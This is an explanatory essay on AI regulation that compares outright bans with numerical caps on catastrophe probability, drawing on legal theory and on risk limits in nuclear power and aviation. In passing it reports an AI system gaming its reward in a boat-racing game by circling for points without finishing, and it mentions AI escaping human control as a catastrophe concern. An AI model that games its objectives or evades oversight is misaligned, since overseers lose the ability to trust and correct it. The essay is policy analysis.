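# Banning AI development or capping its catastrophe risk: two forms of regulation compared

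## What is the difference between banning an activity and capping its risk?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, which a few companies train with enormous computing power. People have many fears about these systems, but the most drastic legal proposals are driven by fear of catastrophe, meaning mass death, a permanent loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) raises concerns that include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, terrorists acquiring biological weapons, and AI systems that evade human control and cause large-scale harm on their own.

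A legislature can regulate a dangerous activity with a conduct ban or a probability cap. A conduct ban forbids the activity regardless of how risky a particular instance is. A probability cap permits the activity only while its estimated probability of catastrophe stays below a stated number. The alcohol limit for drivers is a conduct ban, because a driver over the limit commits an offence however well she drives. US aviation has something close to a probability cap. Failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

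The difference shows most clearly when both forms apply to the same activity. These two clauses are invented:

A ban might forbid anyone to train an AI system that can design and train a more capable successor without human help. A cap could allow the same training, but only by those who have first shown the regulator that the probability of the system causing a catastrophe is below one in a million per year.

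### Who has to prove what

Under the ban, a company planning a training run has to work out whether the planned system fits the description. That can be hard, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, and a cautious company will avoid systems that come close to fitting. But the company does not have to prove to anyone that it is complying. If it trains the system, a prosecutor has to prove afterwards that it did so and that the system can do what the clause describes. Courts are familiar with the evidence: training logs, records of chip purchases, emails, engineers' testimony and test results on the finished model. The regulator mostly has to detect violations. Lawyers may well argue over whether a system still works "without human help" if a technician has to restart it after a crash, but that dispute is about what the system does, and the court does not have to work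 out how dangerous it was.

Under the cap, the burden of proof shifts to the company, which must show before training starts that the risk is within the limit. It needs a risk model that sets out the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, tests of earlier models, expert estimates for the steps that no test covers, and an account of how its safeguards might fail. It would probably present all this as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

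The regulator then has to decide whether the argument holds. Koessler and colleagues expect each case to take a lot of effort and expertise. They also think the regulator may have to produce its own risk estimates, since a company gains from a low one. Neither side has all the evidence, because the company knows what its models can do and how people use them, while the government has the intelligence on who might misuse them and where society is vulnerable.

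A court's task under the cap depends on how the case arises. If the company never sought approval, the case is as simple as under the ban. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, imagine a similar scheme for driving, in which skilled drivers can earn an exemption from the alcohol limit by passing a test. They point out that a driver who skipped the test would still break the law, even if she knew her driving was safe. A cap that demands proof in advance therefore includes a small conduct ban, on training without permission. The case is hard when the regulator has refused permission and the company appeals, or has granted it and someone else objects, because the judge then has to deal with the risk estimate itself.

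To enforce a ban, a regulator has to establish whether someone carried out the activity, while enforcing a risk cap eventually requires estimating how likely the activity was to cause a catastrophe. British traffic law contains a rough version of this contrast. The Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to drive while unfit through drink, and a separate offence to drive with more than the prescribed amount of alcohol in the body. A blood reading can settle the second charge, but to prove unfitness the prosecutor needs evidence of the driver's condition at the time.

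The model clause allows training only if the developer has "first shown the regulator" that the probability of catastrophe is below one in a million. If it instead allowed training whenever the probability was in fact that low, developers would judge their own compliance, and one with great faith in its own safety work could wrongly decide that it qualified. Duff and Marshall reject a similar exception to speed limits, for drivers who can safely exceed them, because over-confident drivers would apply it to themselves.

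### A yearly probability for something that can happen only once

A risk of one in a million per year resembles numbers that safety engineers already use. In the UK nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death to a member of the public is considered broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million per plant-year. But nuclear plants and aircraft have long operating histories, with faults and near misses that analysts can count. Human extinction has no such record, because it could happen at most once and would leave nobody to study it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that relevant historical data do not exist even for a loss of control that people might survive.

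One old interpretation treats the probability in a risk cap as a frequency, the proportion of trials in which the event occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains why this fails for single events. A coin tossed exactly once comes up heads either 0% or 100% of the time, whatever its bias. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted this consequence and held that "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". Frequencies also depend on the comparison group. A man's chance of reaching 80 differs according to whether an actuary groups him with males, non-smokers or philosophy professors. This problem is worse for an AI developer. Its new system belongs to a class with no catastrophes if it is grouped with all the language models of the past decade, but it may be the only member of its class if it is grouped only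 with systems that can build their own successors.

The main alternative treats a probability as a degree of belief. On the classic analysis, someone's probability for an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays one unit if the event occurs. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million thinks one dollar is a fair price for a bet that pays a million dollars if it happens. Nobody could collect on that bet if the world ended, so philosophers ask only what price the person regards as fair, without requiring an actual bet.

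A statute can't rely on a developer's own degree of belief. The laws of probability require only that a person's beliefs fit together, and someone can meet that requirement while being almost certain of something absurd. A sincere, wildly optimistic developer would pass. The cap makes the most sense on a third reading, in which the probability of a claim depends on how strongly the available evidence supports it, whatever anyone believes. In the model clause, "the probability is below one in a million" would then mean that a competent assessor with the evidence available at the time would be justified in holding that degree of confidence and no higher. Some philosophers doubt that evidence always fixes such a number. If they are right, two competent assessors could reach different figures from the same safety case without either making a mistake.

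If two assessors disagree about the yearly chance of a catastrophe, waiting won't settle the disagreement. Suppose one puts the chance at one in a million and the other at one in a hundred. The first gives a year without catastrophe a probability of 0.999999 and the second gives it 0.99, so such a year favours the first estimate by a factor of only about 1.01. If both chances stay constant, it takes about 69 such years to double the odds in favour of the first estimate.

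For an event that can happen only once, a yearly probability is the chance that it happens in the coming year, given that it has not happened already. Small yearly chances add up. At a constant one in a million per year, the chance over a century is about one in 10,000 for one system and roughly one in 1,000 for ten systems running side by side. Whether a system meets the cap also depends on when the risk occurs. A system with a total chance of just under one in 10,000 passes if that chance is spread evenly across a century, but exceeds the cap almost a hundredfold if it all falls in the first year after training.

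Koessler and colleagues raise the related problem of how long a period an assessment should cover. Twelve months would suit a company's business cycle, but a group using an AI system to develop a biological weapon might need several years, and its attack would come after the assessed period ended. A careful drafter would therefore have the developer estimate the chance of a catastrophe for each of many future years. The drafter would also have to define "causing" a catastrophe, since some attackers would have succeeded without the system. For dangers that already exist, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that AI adds.

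Punishing someone for creating a risk looks odd at trial, when the harm has often plainly not happened and it is unclear what made it true that there was a risk. Westen (2011), in *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law*, considers this problem for offences in which the risk must exist objectively, whatever the defendant believed. Westen proposes replacing probabilities with a counterfactual judgement, roughly about whether things could easily have gone otherwise. Reading the cap as a claim about evidence is another way to avoid the problem, because the court can ask what the safety case supported on the day the regulator approved it.

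### Limits that look like probability caps

Most of the numbers and thresholds in current AI policy limit something other than the probability of harm.

| Kind of limit | Invented example | What someone has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Notify the regulator of any training run above 10^26 operations | How much computation the run uses |
| Capability threshold | Add safeguards once a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon | What the model can do in tests |
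| Cap on the size of harm | Run no system that could kill more than 1,000 people, however unlikely that is | The worst that could happen |
| Probability cap | Train no system whose yearly chance of causing a catastrophe reaches one in a million | How likely a catastrophe is |

A compute threshold triggers regulation when training a model takes more than a set amount of computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists as advantages that developers can estimate training compute before they build a model and that data centre operators may be able to verify it. But the report rates compute a weak predictor of risk, partly because it does not measure how a model spreads through the economy.

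Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, never to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (2025) argues instead that because the risk of catastrophe is so hard to assess, a pause on development should rest on something people can measure, and that compute is the best candidate. Both positions accept that risk estimates are weak, but they disagree about whether a crude but workable measure is good enough to stop an activity.

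A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use such thresholds to trigger stronger security and deployment controls, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Capability is closer to risk than compute is, but a capable model may do little damage in a well-defended world. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds mostly capture the possibility of harm and leave out external factors such as who the attackers are. OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds", but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 0% for expressing the company's risk tolerance as a numerical severity and a numerical probability.

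Compute and capability thresholds are both triggers to which a legislature can attach any consequence, from a reporting duty to a prohibition. The description of the model ban includes a capability threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises a bill that also includes one, since it would forbid systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks.

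Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on likelihood and severity together. A probability cap is the special case in which the law fixes the severity at catastrophe and sets a numerical limit on the likelihood. They would use such numbers to inform decisions about AI but not to determine them, at least until the estimates improve. Their definition also covers limits expressed in words, such as an instruction to proceed only if the risk is low, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise accepts risk estimates such as "moderate" or "critical". Neither is a probability cap, because a developer and a regulator can agree that a risk is "low" even if their estimates of its probability differ by a factor of a thousand.

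A cap on the size of harm doesn't account for likelihood. If anyone can describe a believable way for a system to cause a million deaths, the system fails a 1,000-death limit, however unlikely that outcome is. Such a cap effectively bans AI systems that could conceivably cause a catastrophe.

### The judgement of risk inside a ban

The model ban rests on a judgement about risk, which the legislature makes once, for a whole class of conduct, before any particular developer comes along. The ban itself contains no probability, and a court doesn't need one to apply it. In Duff and Marshall's example, a society that allows driving has to weigh harms against benefits and decide which risks to accept, and the limits it then sets will catch some drivers who could safely have gone faster. Some bans cover many acts that create no risk at all. Fissell (2014), in *Abstract Risk and the Politics of the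 Criminal Law*, gives the example of under-age possession of alcohol, where the young person may be quite mature and may never drink it.

Legislators who vote for the model ban have concluded that training the systems it covers is too dangerous as a class, even when done by careful developers. They need not agree on the probability of catastrophe. One may put it at one in ten and another at one in 10,000, and both can find that too high. Under the cap, the legislature still decides how much risk is tolerable, but the developer and the regulator later estimate the risk of each system. Legal theorists discuss this difference in timing as a distinction between rules and standards.

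A cap can take account of new facts without a change in the law. If a company finds a training method that really is safe, it can include the method in its next safety case. Under a ban, the method's safety is no defence, and the company has to persuade the legislature to change the law. An over-cautious ban also stops every safe project in the class until it is repealed. Under a cap, the regulator estimates the risk separately for each applicant, and one estimate that is far too low can let a dangerous system through.

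## Which of the two is a rule and which is a standard?

Lawyers call a legal norm a rule if the lawmaker settles its content before anyone acts, and a standard if someone settles it when applying it to a case. A 55 mph speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive safely is a standard because a police officer or judge has to decide what safe driving required in the circumstances. Both model clauses look like rules at first. The ban forbids a described activity, and the cap contains a number, which seems as firm as a speed limit.

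The distinction matters because it determines who does the difficult research, and how often. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), the best-known economic analysis of the choice, is built on this point. A legislature that writes a rule about dumping chemicals must first find out which chemicals are dangerous and in what amounts. If it only forbids "unreasonable" dumping, every factory and every court that hears a case has to look into the question for itself.

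### What it costs to decide in advance

A rule usually costs more to create than a standard but less to use, so it becomes cheaper overall once enough people have used it for the savings to cover the extra cost of creating it.

Suppose a legislature can research and write a detailed rule for $20 million, or enact a short standard for $2 million. Checking one act against the rule costs $10,000, including a share of the cost of later court cases. Checking the same act against the standard costs $100,000, because the company and the court have to do the research that the legislature skipped. The rule costs $18 million more to write and saves $90,000 per act, so it pays for itself after 200 acts. The table gives the total cost in four invented situations.

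| Situation | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 similar acts, each costing $100,000 to assess under the standard | $120 million | $1,002 million |
| 20 similar acts, each costing $100,000 to assess | $20.2 million | $4 million |
| 20 similar acts, each costing $5 million to assess | $20.2 million | $102 million |
| 20 acts of ten different kinds, each act costing $5 million to assess | $200.2 million | $102 million |

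Rules therefore suit conduct that is frequent and much the same each time, such as driving. Frontier training runs are neither frequent nor uniform. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that only a handful of developers and systems can be at the frontier at any given time. The runs also differ in their methods, their data and the tools the finished system can use, so research on one may not carry over to the next.

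On frequency alone, Kaplow's comparison favours a standard, as in the second row. But that row assumes a cheap assessment, and a full safety case for a frontier system could easily cost millions. At $5 million per run, the rule recovers its $20 million research cost by the fourth run. If the legislature has to research ten kinds of training run separately, as in the last row, the standard is cheaper again. The case for a rule is also weaker if new training methods force the legislature to repeat its research every two years, because it spends the $20 million each time and few runs take place in between.

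The legislature can save money by writing a less detailed rule. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats the level of detail in a law as separate from its timing, so a legislature can settle a law's content in advance and still leave it crude. In the last row, the legislature could do one study and ban all ten kinds of run. This would bring the cost of the rule back to about $20 million, but it would also forbid some runs that a more detailed rule would have allowed.

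None of these sums includes the harm itself. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, lowering its probability by one in a million is worth $100 million, which is more than the difference between the rule and the standard in any row with 20 acts. For catastrophic risks, the cost of running the law matters much less than how often a dangerous system gets through under each form.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. This would be a serious objection to a cap that courts applied only after training, when the damage might already have happened. The model cap avoids this objection by making the regulator decide before training starts. The company still has to plan the run, and perhaps buy the chips for it, before it knows whether the run is allowed.

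### Where the words and the purpose come apart

Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) treats the occasional wrong result as part of what makes something a rule. A minimum driving age of 16 is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. It is overinclusive, because it also stops responsible 15-year-olds, and underinclusive, because it does nothing about reckless adults. An official who makes an exception whenever applying the limit would not serve its purpose is using it as a rule of thumb. The limit is a rule in Schauer's sense only if officials follow it even when it gives the wrong result. How far a law is a rule depends on how officials treat its words, so nobody can establish it just by reading the statute.

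The model ban is overinclusive if some company could train a self-improving system safely. It is underinclusive because it permits a system that can design pathogens but can't train a successor. If judges began to acquit companies that proved their training run had been safe, the ban would become something close to a cap, except that the hearing would take place after the training run. To keep it a ban, courts would have to convict people who may have endangered nobody. Legal theorists defend some laws of this kind as prophylactic rules, which forbid more than the harmful conduct they target because that conduct is hard to identify case by case.

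Officials can usually correct overinclusion more easily than underinclusion. Schauer's example is a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. Someone who lets in a well-behaved guide dog doesn't seem to be claiming much power, but someone who extends the rule to bears and pigs seems to be making a new rule. Schauer cautions that this impression depends on a view about which misuse of official power is worse. Criminal courts tend to favor correcting overinclusion, since they read statutes narrowly. That is unfortunate for a ban meant to prevent catastrophe, because a dangerous system just outside the wording could do far more damage than the loss of a few safe projects.

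Part of the cap is a rule in Schauer's sense too. A regulator who estimates the risk at two in a million has to refuse permission, even if she thinks the system would cure several cancers. Schauer describes a traffic officer who may measure a car's speed and ticket anyone above 55 mph, but may not choose the limit or excuse a driver. The regulator's authority has similar limits, but she has no instrument that measures risk the way a radar gun measures speed.

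### Three rules for ageing pilots, and a fourth

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Diver (1983) identifies three virtues in the wording of a rule, which offer a way to judge how much the number in a cap helps. A transparent rule uses words whose meaning everyone in the relevant community accepts. An accessible rule is one that people can apply to a real situation without too much effort. A congruent rule produces the behaviour the rulemaker wanted.

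Diver's example is the retirement of airline pilots. The rulemaker wants a pilot to stop flying once the expected cost of the accidents he might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. Diver compares three ways to write this down:

- Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft after turning 60, which was the actual US rule at the time.
- Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident.
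- Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft if their combination of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements appears in a set of tables.

The age limit is transparent and easy to apply, but it grounds many pilots who could safely keep flying. "Unreasonable risk" seems close to what the rulemaker wants, but people will interpret it very differently. The tables might separate safe pilots from dangerous ones quite accurately, but they are laborious to use.

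Diver suggests an experiment to compare such wordings, while warning that it would be expensive and imperfect. Researchers would give hypothetical cases to a sample of the people who have to use the rule. They would measure transparency by how much these people agreed, accessibility by how much time or money they spent, and congruence by how often they gave the answer the rulemaker wanted.

A fourth version could be a probability cap: nobody may fly a commercial aircraft if their chance of causing a fatal accident in the coming year exceeds one in 10,000. Every word is clear, but two doctors given the file of a 58-year-old with high blood pressure and 20,000 hours of flying experience might well disagree about whether he may fly. Both would also have to do a lot of work to reach an answer. In Diver's experiment, this version would score far below the age limit on transparency, and perhaps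 no better than "unreasonable risk".

The number makes the rule more congruent in one respect, because it refers directly to the danger. But it leaves out the cost of replacing the pilot, which the rulemaker also cares about. The model cap for AI similarly leaves out the benefits a system would have.

### Precise words, disputed answers

The two doctors could consult the accident records of thousands of earlier pilots. Assessors of frontier AI have no comparable record of catastrophes, and their disagreements can be much larger. Suppose one competent assessor puts a system's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe at one in 10 million, and another puts it at one in 10,000. The first estimate is a tenth of the model cap of one in a million, and the second is a hundred times the cap. The assessors agree on what the cap means but disagree about how likely the safeguards are to fail, so the regulator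 has to decide which of them to believe. Until she does, the company doesn't know what the law allows it to do. The cap is therefore a standard, even though it sets an exact number.

A ban can become a standard too, if its wording is vague enough. If a statute forbade "dangerously intelligent" systems, each company would have to guess how a court would read the phrase. The court would then have to decide how dangerous the system was, which a ban is supposed to make unnecessary. A ban on "superintelligence" has the same weakness if the statute doesn't define the word, and the bills and proposals that do define it define it differently.

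Whether a law's text is precise and whether people can agree on how it applies are therefore separate questions. The table gives an invented clause for each combination.

| | Determinate application | Disputed application |
|---|---|---|
| Precise text | Train no model with more than 10^26 operations | Train no system whose yearly chance of causing a catastrophe reaches one in a million |
| Vague text | Train no "unreasonably risky" system, in an industry where everyone takes this to mean a system that fails the regulator's published tests | Train no "dangerously intelligent" system |

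The clause at the bottom left follows Diver's warning against judging a rule by its words alone. If everyone in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the vague rule for pilots would be as transparent as the age limit.

The model ban mostly belongs at the top left. It clearly applies to a system that designs and trains a better successor without human help, and not to a spam filter. Some cases in between would be hard. For example, a successor might be better at mathematics but worse at languages, and lawyers could argue about whether it was "more capable".

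A regulator could try to make the cap more like a rule by prescribing a formula that converts the results of 20 tests into a probability. Any two assessors would then get the same figure, but they would be agreeing only about test scores. The cap would have become a capability threshold with a probability attached. If the formula was badly wrong, every assessor who used it would make the same mistake.

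Diver gives a reason why a permit scheme like the cap tends to have less transparent criteria than a prohibition. Officials who grant licences have to predict how a large, complicated activity will turn out, whereas a prohibition usually concerns a single act. Predictions based on simple tests are often wrong, so drafters of licensing laws put more weight on congruence and less on transparency.

Diver's analysis doesn't settle how precise an AI law should be. Transparent wording suits harmful conduct that is easy to conceal, because clear rules are easier to enforce, but flexible or intricate wording is better where mistakes would do great harm. Both conditions apply to a secret training run that could end in catastrophe.

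Diver also expects legislatures to favour open-ended phrases, because members with different values can agree on them more easily. A ban that doesn't define "superintelligence" might therefore be the easiest version to pass, and it would leave the courts with the most to decide.

### Descriptions that go out of date

A precisely worded ban has to describe the danger using a proxy that people can check. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, examines what happens when such a proxy fails. The word "misspecification" comes from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming it would do so by finishing the course quickly. The system got a higher score by driving in tight circles and repeatedly collecting the same bonuses, without ever finishing the race. Governance misspecification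 is the legal version of this mistake, in which a law relies on a proxy that does not serve the law's purpose.

One of the historical cases, the US export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s, closely resembles a compute threshold. The government wanted to stop other countries from using supercomputers to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, and in 1991 the threshold was 195 million operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers kept getting faster, and foreign manufacturers sold them too, so the controls hurt American companies without keeping the technology from anyone. The government raised the threshold in 1994, 1996 and 1999, and then three times in 2000, when it reached 85 billion operations per second, more than 400 times the 1991 figure.

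By then the measure itself had stopped working. In the late 1990s, engineers learned to link many ordinary computers into clusters that could outperform most supercomputers, so anyone could exceed the limit by combining machines that each fell below it. The government still kept the measure until 2006.

A ban based on training compute would face a similar problem, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021, partly because algorithms improved and partly because computing got cheaper. As algorithms improved, a legislature would have to keep lowering its compute threshold. This is likely to be harder politically than raising an export limit, since each change would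 forbid training runs that had been legal.

People can also exploit a description on purpose. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down on their target before completing a full circle, so they were arguably never in orbit. The Soviets did not agree to a ban covering such missiles until 1979. A company could try to evade the model ban in the same way, by having an engineer click "approve" at every step so that the system no longer works "without human help".

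*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends that legislators state a law's purpose in its text, review the law regularly and update it quickly. A stated purpose would make it easier for a court to reject the engineer's clicks as a sham. But honest companies can rely less on the law's wording as judges give more weight to its purpose.

Quick updates can still come too late. In October 2022, the US government began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its chips to comply and sold the modified versions there. On October 17, 2023, a year after the original controls, the Commerce Department announced a rule that stopped those sales too, and it took effect within a week. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised that if companies designed another chip around the line, "I'm going to control it the very next day". If a ban on dangerous training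 had a similar year-long gap, a single run could be enough to cause the catastrophe.

A cap is less exposed to this kind of failure because it refers directly to the risk of catastrophe and needs no proxy. Diver observes that more transparent wording may replace errors of misapplication with errors of misspecification. Choosing a cap over a ban does the reverse. Fewer dangerous systems escape through gaps in the legal definition, but the regulator may approve one because she believed a faulty safety case.

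### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues distinguish open-ended principles, such as a requirement that frontier AI systems be safe and secure, from specific rules, such as a duty to test models for dangerous capabilities under a particular protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and can encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend that governments rely mainly on principles at first, have regulators and outside parties closely watch how developers comply, and urgently build up their own expertise. Some requirements could be rules from the start, and more could become rules as knowledge grows.

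Schuett and colleagues base the recommendation on the assumptions that people understand the risks poorly, that the risks are changing fast and that many safety practices are still new. They also assume that developers are best placed to invent better practices and can cope with legal uncertainty, although developers' incentives don't match the public interest. In their view, regulators lack expertise and information but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They accept that relying more on rules might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong.

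A probability cap looks like the kind of specific rule that would come at the end of this process, but its application is so uncertain that it works more like one of the principles at the beginning and needs the same close oversight. That oversight depends on the assumption that regulators can judge work they couldn't do themselves. This is plausible for something like computer security, where an inspector who could not have designed a company's defences may still notice that they are weak, but much less so for a claim that the risk is below one in a million. A regulator who can't build a good risk model will struggle to find the flaw in someone else's, especially when the company that built it stands to gain from a low estimate.

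Moving from principles to rules also requires regulators to learn from experience, and they will learn some things much faster than others. Suppose they approve 50 systems, and each operates for a year without causing a catastrophe. They may then know which tests are informative and which safeguards break, and could write good rules about both. But they would have learned almost nothing about whether each system's yearly risk was one in a million or one in 10,000, because a year without a catastrophe would be very likely in either case.

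## How have probability caps worked in nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight?

Engineers and regulators have used numerical limits on the risk of rare disasters for about 50 years. The table lists five such limits, covering nuclear reactors, airliners, space launches and a possible mission to bring back rock and soil from Mars. Only the launch limit is a number that companies are legally required to meet. For reactors and airliners, most of the legal requirements are detailed engineering rules.

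| Limit | Legal force | How engineers show they meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage in a US reactor: below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Benchmark for the regulator | Probabilistic risk assessment |
| Large early release of radioactive material from a US reactor: below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | Benchmark for the regulator | The same assessment, extended to the containment building |
| Any one catastrophic failure on an airliner: about 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Guidance on a binding rule that has no number | Failure analysis, component data and tests |
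| Public casualties from a US space launch: an expected number of at most 0.0001 | Binding | Models of failures, debris and where people are |
| Escape of one unsterilised particle from a Mars sample: below 1 in a million | Proposal | Analysis and tests of the containers |

### Goals for nuclear reactors

The worst reactor accidents begin with core damage, in which the fuel overheats and starts to melt. Radioactive material then reaches the public if it escapes the containment, the thick-walled building around the reactor.

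The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the Commission wanted nuclear plants to add no significant risk to the lives of people nearby. It decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying promptly in an accident, and that the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of dying of cancer. Industry guidance for new reactors converts these goals into yearly chances of death of one in two million and one in 500,000 respectively.

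Those health figures are impractical for routine decisions about a single plant, so the NRC mostly uses the probabilities of two events that come earlier in an accident. In 1990 the Commission endorsed a core-damage probability below one in 10,000 per reactor-year as a useful benchmark. In 1997 its staff proposed one in 100,000 for a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby have evacuated.

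The NRC took more than a decade to arrive at that second figure. Its 1986 policy included a guideline that the chance of a "large release" should be below one in a million per year, but didn't define a large release. NRC staff gave up trying to define it in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals behind it. Anyone who drafts a cap on "catastrophe" could have the same trouble, because defining the term is much harder than writing down a number.

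None of these figures is a condition of a licence. In 1990 the Commission found that a sample of plants did better than the health goals required, but it still judged the estimates too uncertain to use as licensing standards. A plant gets its licence by complying with engineering rules. One of them, the single-failure criterion, requires a safety system to work even if one of its components fails, and the NRC applies it without explicitly considering how much that component matters to the overall risk. The figures help the NRC judge whether its rules are strict enough and whether a new requirement is worth its cost. If a plant wants to change its licence and its estimated risk is above either benchmark, the NRC expects it to propose only changes that lower the risk or leave it the same. Koessler and colleagues describe US nuclear regulators as an exception because they use risk thresholds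 in this indirect way. In other industries, companies more often compare their estimates with a threshold directly.

A recent draft of Part 53, the NRC's new licensing rules for advanced reactors, would have turned the health goals into legal limits. Annie Caputo, then a commissioner, deleted the limits and explained why in *Summary of Commissioner Caputo’s Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021*. She wrote that the Commission had always intended the goals for judging reactors in general, not individual plants. She also argued that hard risk limits conflict with the agency's legal duty to consider the costs of any requirement that goes beyond adequate protection of the public.

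The final version, the eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, requires applicants to use risk measures and objectives that are "acceptable to" the NRC. The NRC chose this over a binding number, even after 40 years of work on these estimates. Applicants propose the measures themselves, as the law firm K&L Gates notes in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), and the NRC does not expect a plant to demonstrate continuously that it meets the objectives. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* objects that applicants still have no clear definition of "safe enough".

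The goals also omit much of what people fear from a nuclear accident. They cover only deaths, so a plant could meet them even if an accident made a whole district uninhabitable. In 2000, NRC staff considered a goal for land contamination but advised against it because they could not predict contamination well enough.

### How engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks a rare accident into a chain of more common failures. Engineers first list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of grid power. For each one, they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail.

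Suppose a reactor loses grid power once every 20 years on average. It still has to cool its fuel, so emergency generators should start and run the pumps. If they don't, a pump driven by the reactor's steam can cool the core until the power returns. Suppose also that the generators fail in one of every 100 such emergencies, and the steam-driven pump fails one of every 50 times it is needed.

| Generators | Steam-driven pump | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
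|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | 0.05 × 0.99 | 0.0495 | Core safe |
| Fail | Works | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.98 | 0.00049 | Core safe |
| Fail | Fails | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 | 0.00001 | Core damage |

This sequence therefore causes core damage about once in 100,000 years. The engineers repeat the exercise for every initiating event and add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage. If the total were one in 10,000 per year, the plant would be at the NRC's benchmark. To estimate large early releases, they add another branch for the containment. If the containment failed early in one of every ten core-damage accidents, the chance of a large early release would be one in 100,000 per year, the other benchmark.

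The generators' failure rate comes from a second diagram, a fault tree, which traces a failure back to its possible causes. If the plant has two generators and each fails to start one time in ten, both will fail one time in 100, provided the failures are independent. Plants test their generators regularly, so engineers can count how often one fails to start.

Independence is much harder to check. Suppose one in every 100 losses of grid power comes from a flood that also disables the generators and the steam-driven pump. Such floods alone would then cause core damage at a rate of 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000, per year. An engineer who left them out could get an answer about 50 times too low even with correct arithmetic. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid power, the tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

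Finally, the engineers replace each input with a range of plausible values and run the calculation thousands of times, drawing new values from the ranges for each run. The NRC compares the mean of the results with its goals. The spread of the results reflects uncertainty about the numbers in the tree, but doesn't account for accidents that nobody thought to include.

### Fifty years of checking the estimates

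The first full assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, analysed two American plants and estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The study's public summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

The NRC then asked outside experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Their 1978 report praised the method as a major advance. But they could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and they concluded that its error ranges were "greatly understated", partly because of too little data and poor statistics. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the public summary and stopped treating the overall risk estimate as reliable.

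Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and little radiation escaped. Until then, regulators had worried mostly about the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. Its ranking of the dangers had been useful even though nobody could trust its estimate of the total risk.

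American reactors cooled by ordinary water, the type in the study, have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. That is four times the rate the study estimated, but a single accident is weak evidence. If the study's estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year were right, there would still have been a 22% chance of at least one core melt in that time. The American record is compatible, by the usual statistical test, with any rate from about one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 per reactor-year.

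Reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 years in total, over which the 1975 study's estimate would predict about one core melt. There have been major core melts at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where three cores were destroyed. The rate is therefore about one per 7,000 reactor-years counting accidents, or one per 4,000 counting reactors. Chernobyl had a very different design from the American plants. The worldwide record suggests that the study's estimate was too low for reactors in general, though probably not by a factor of 100.

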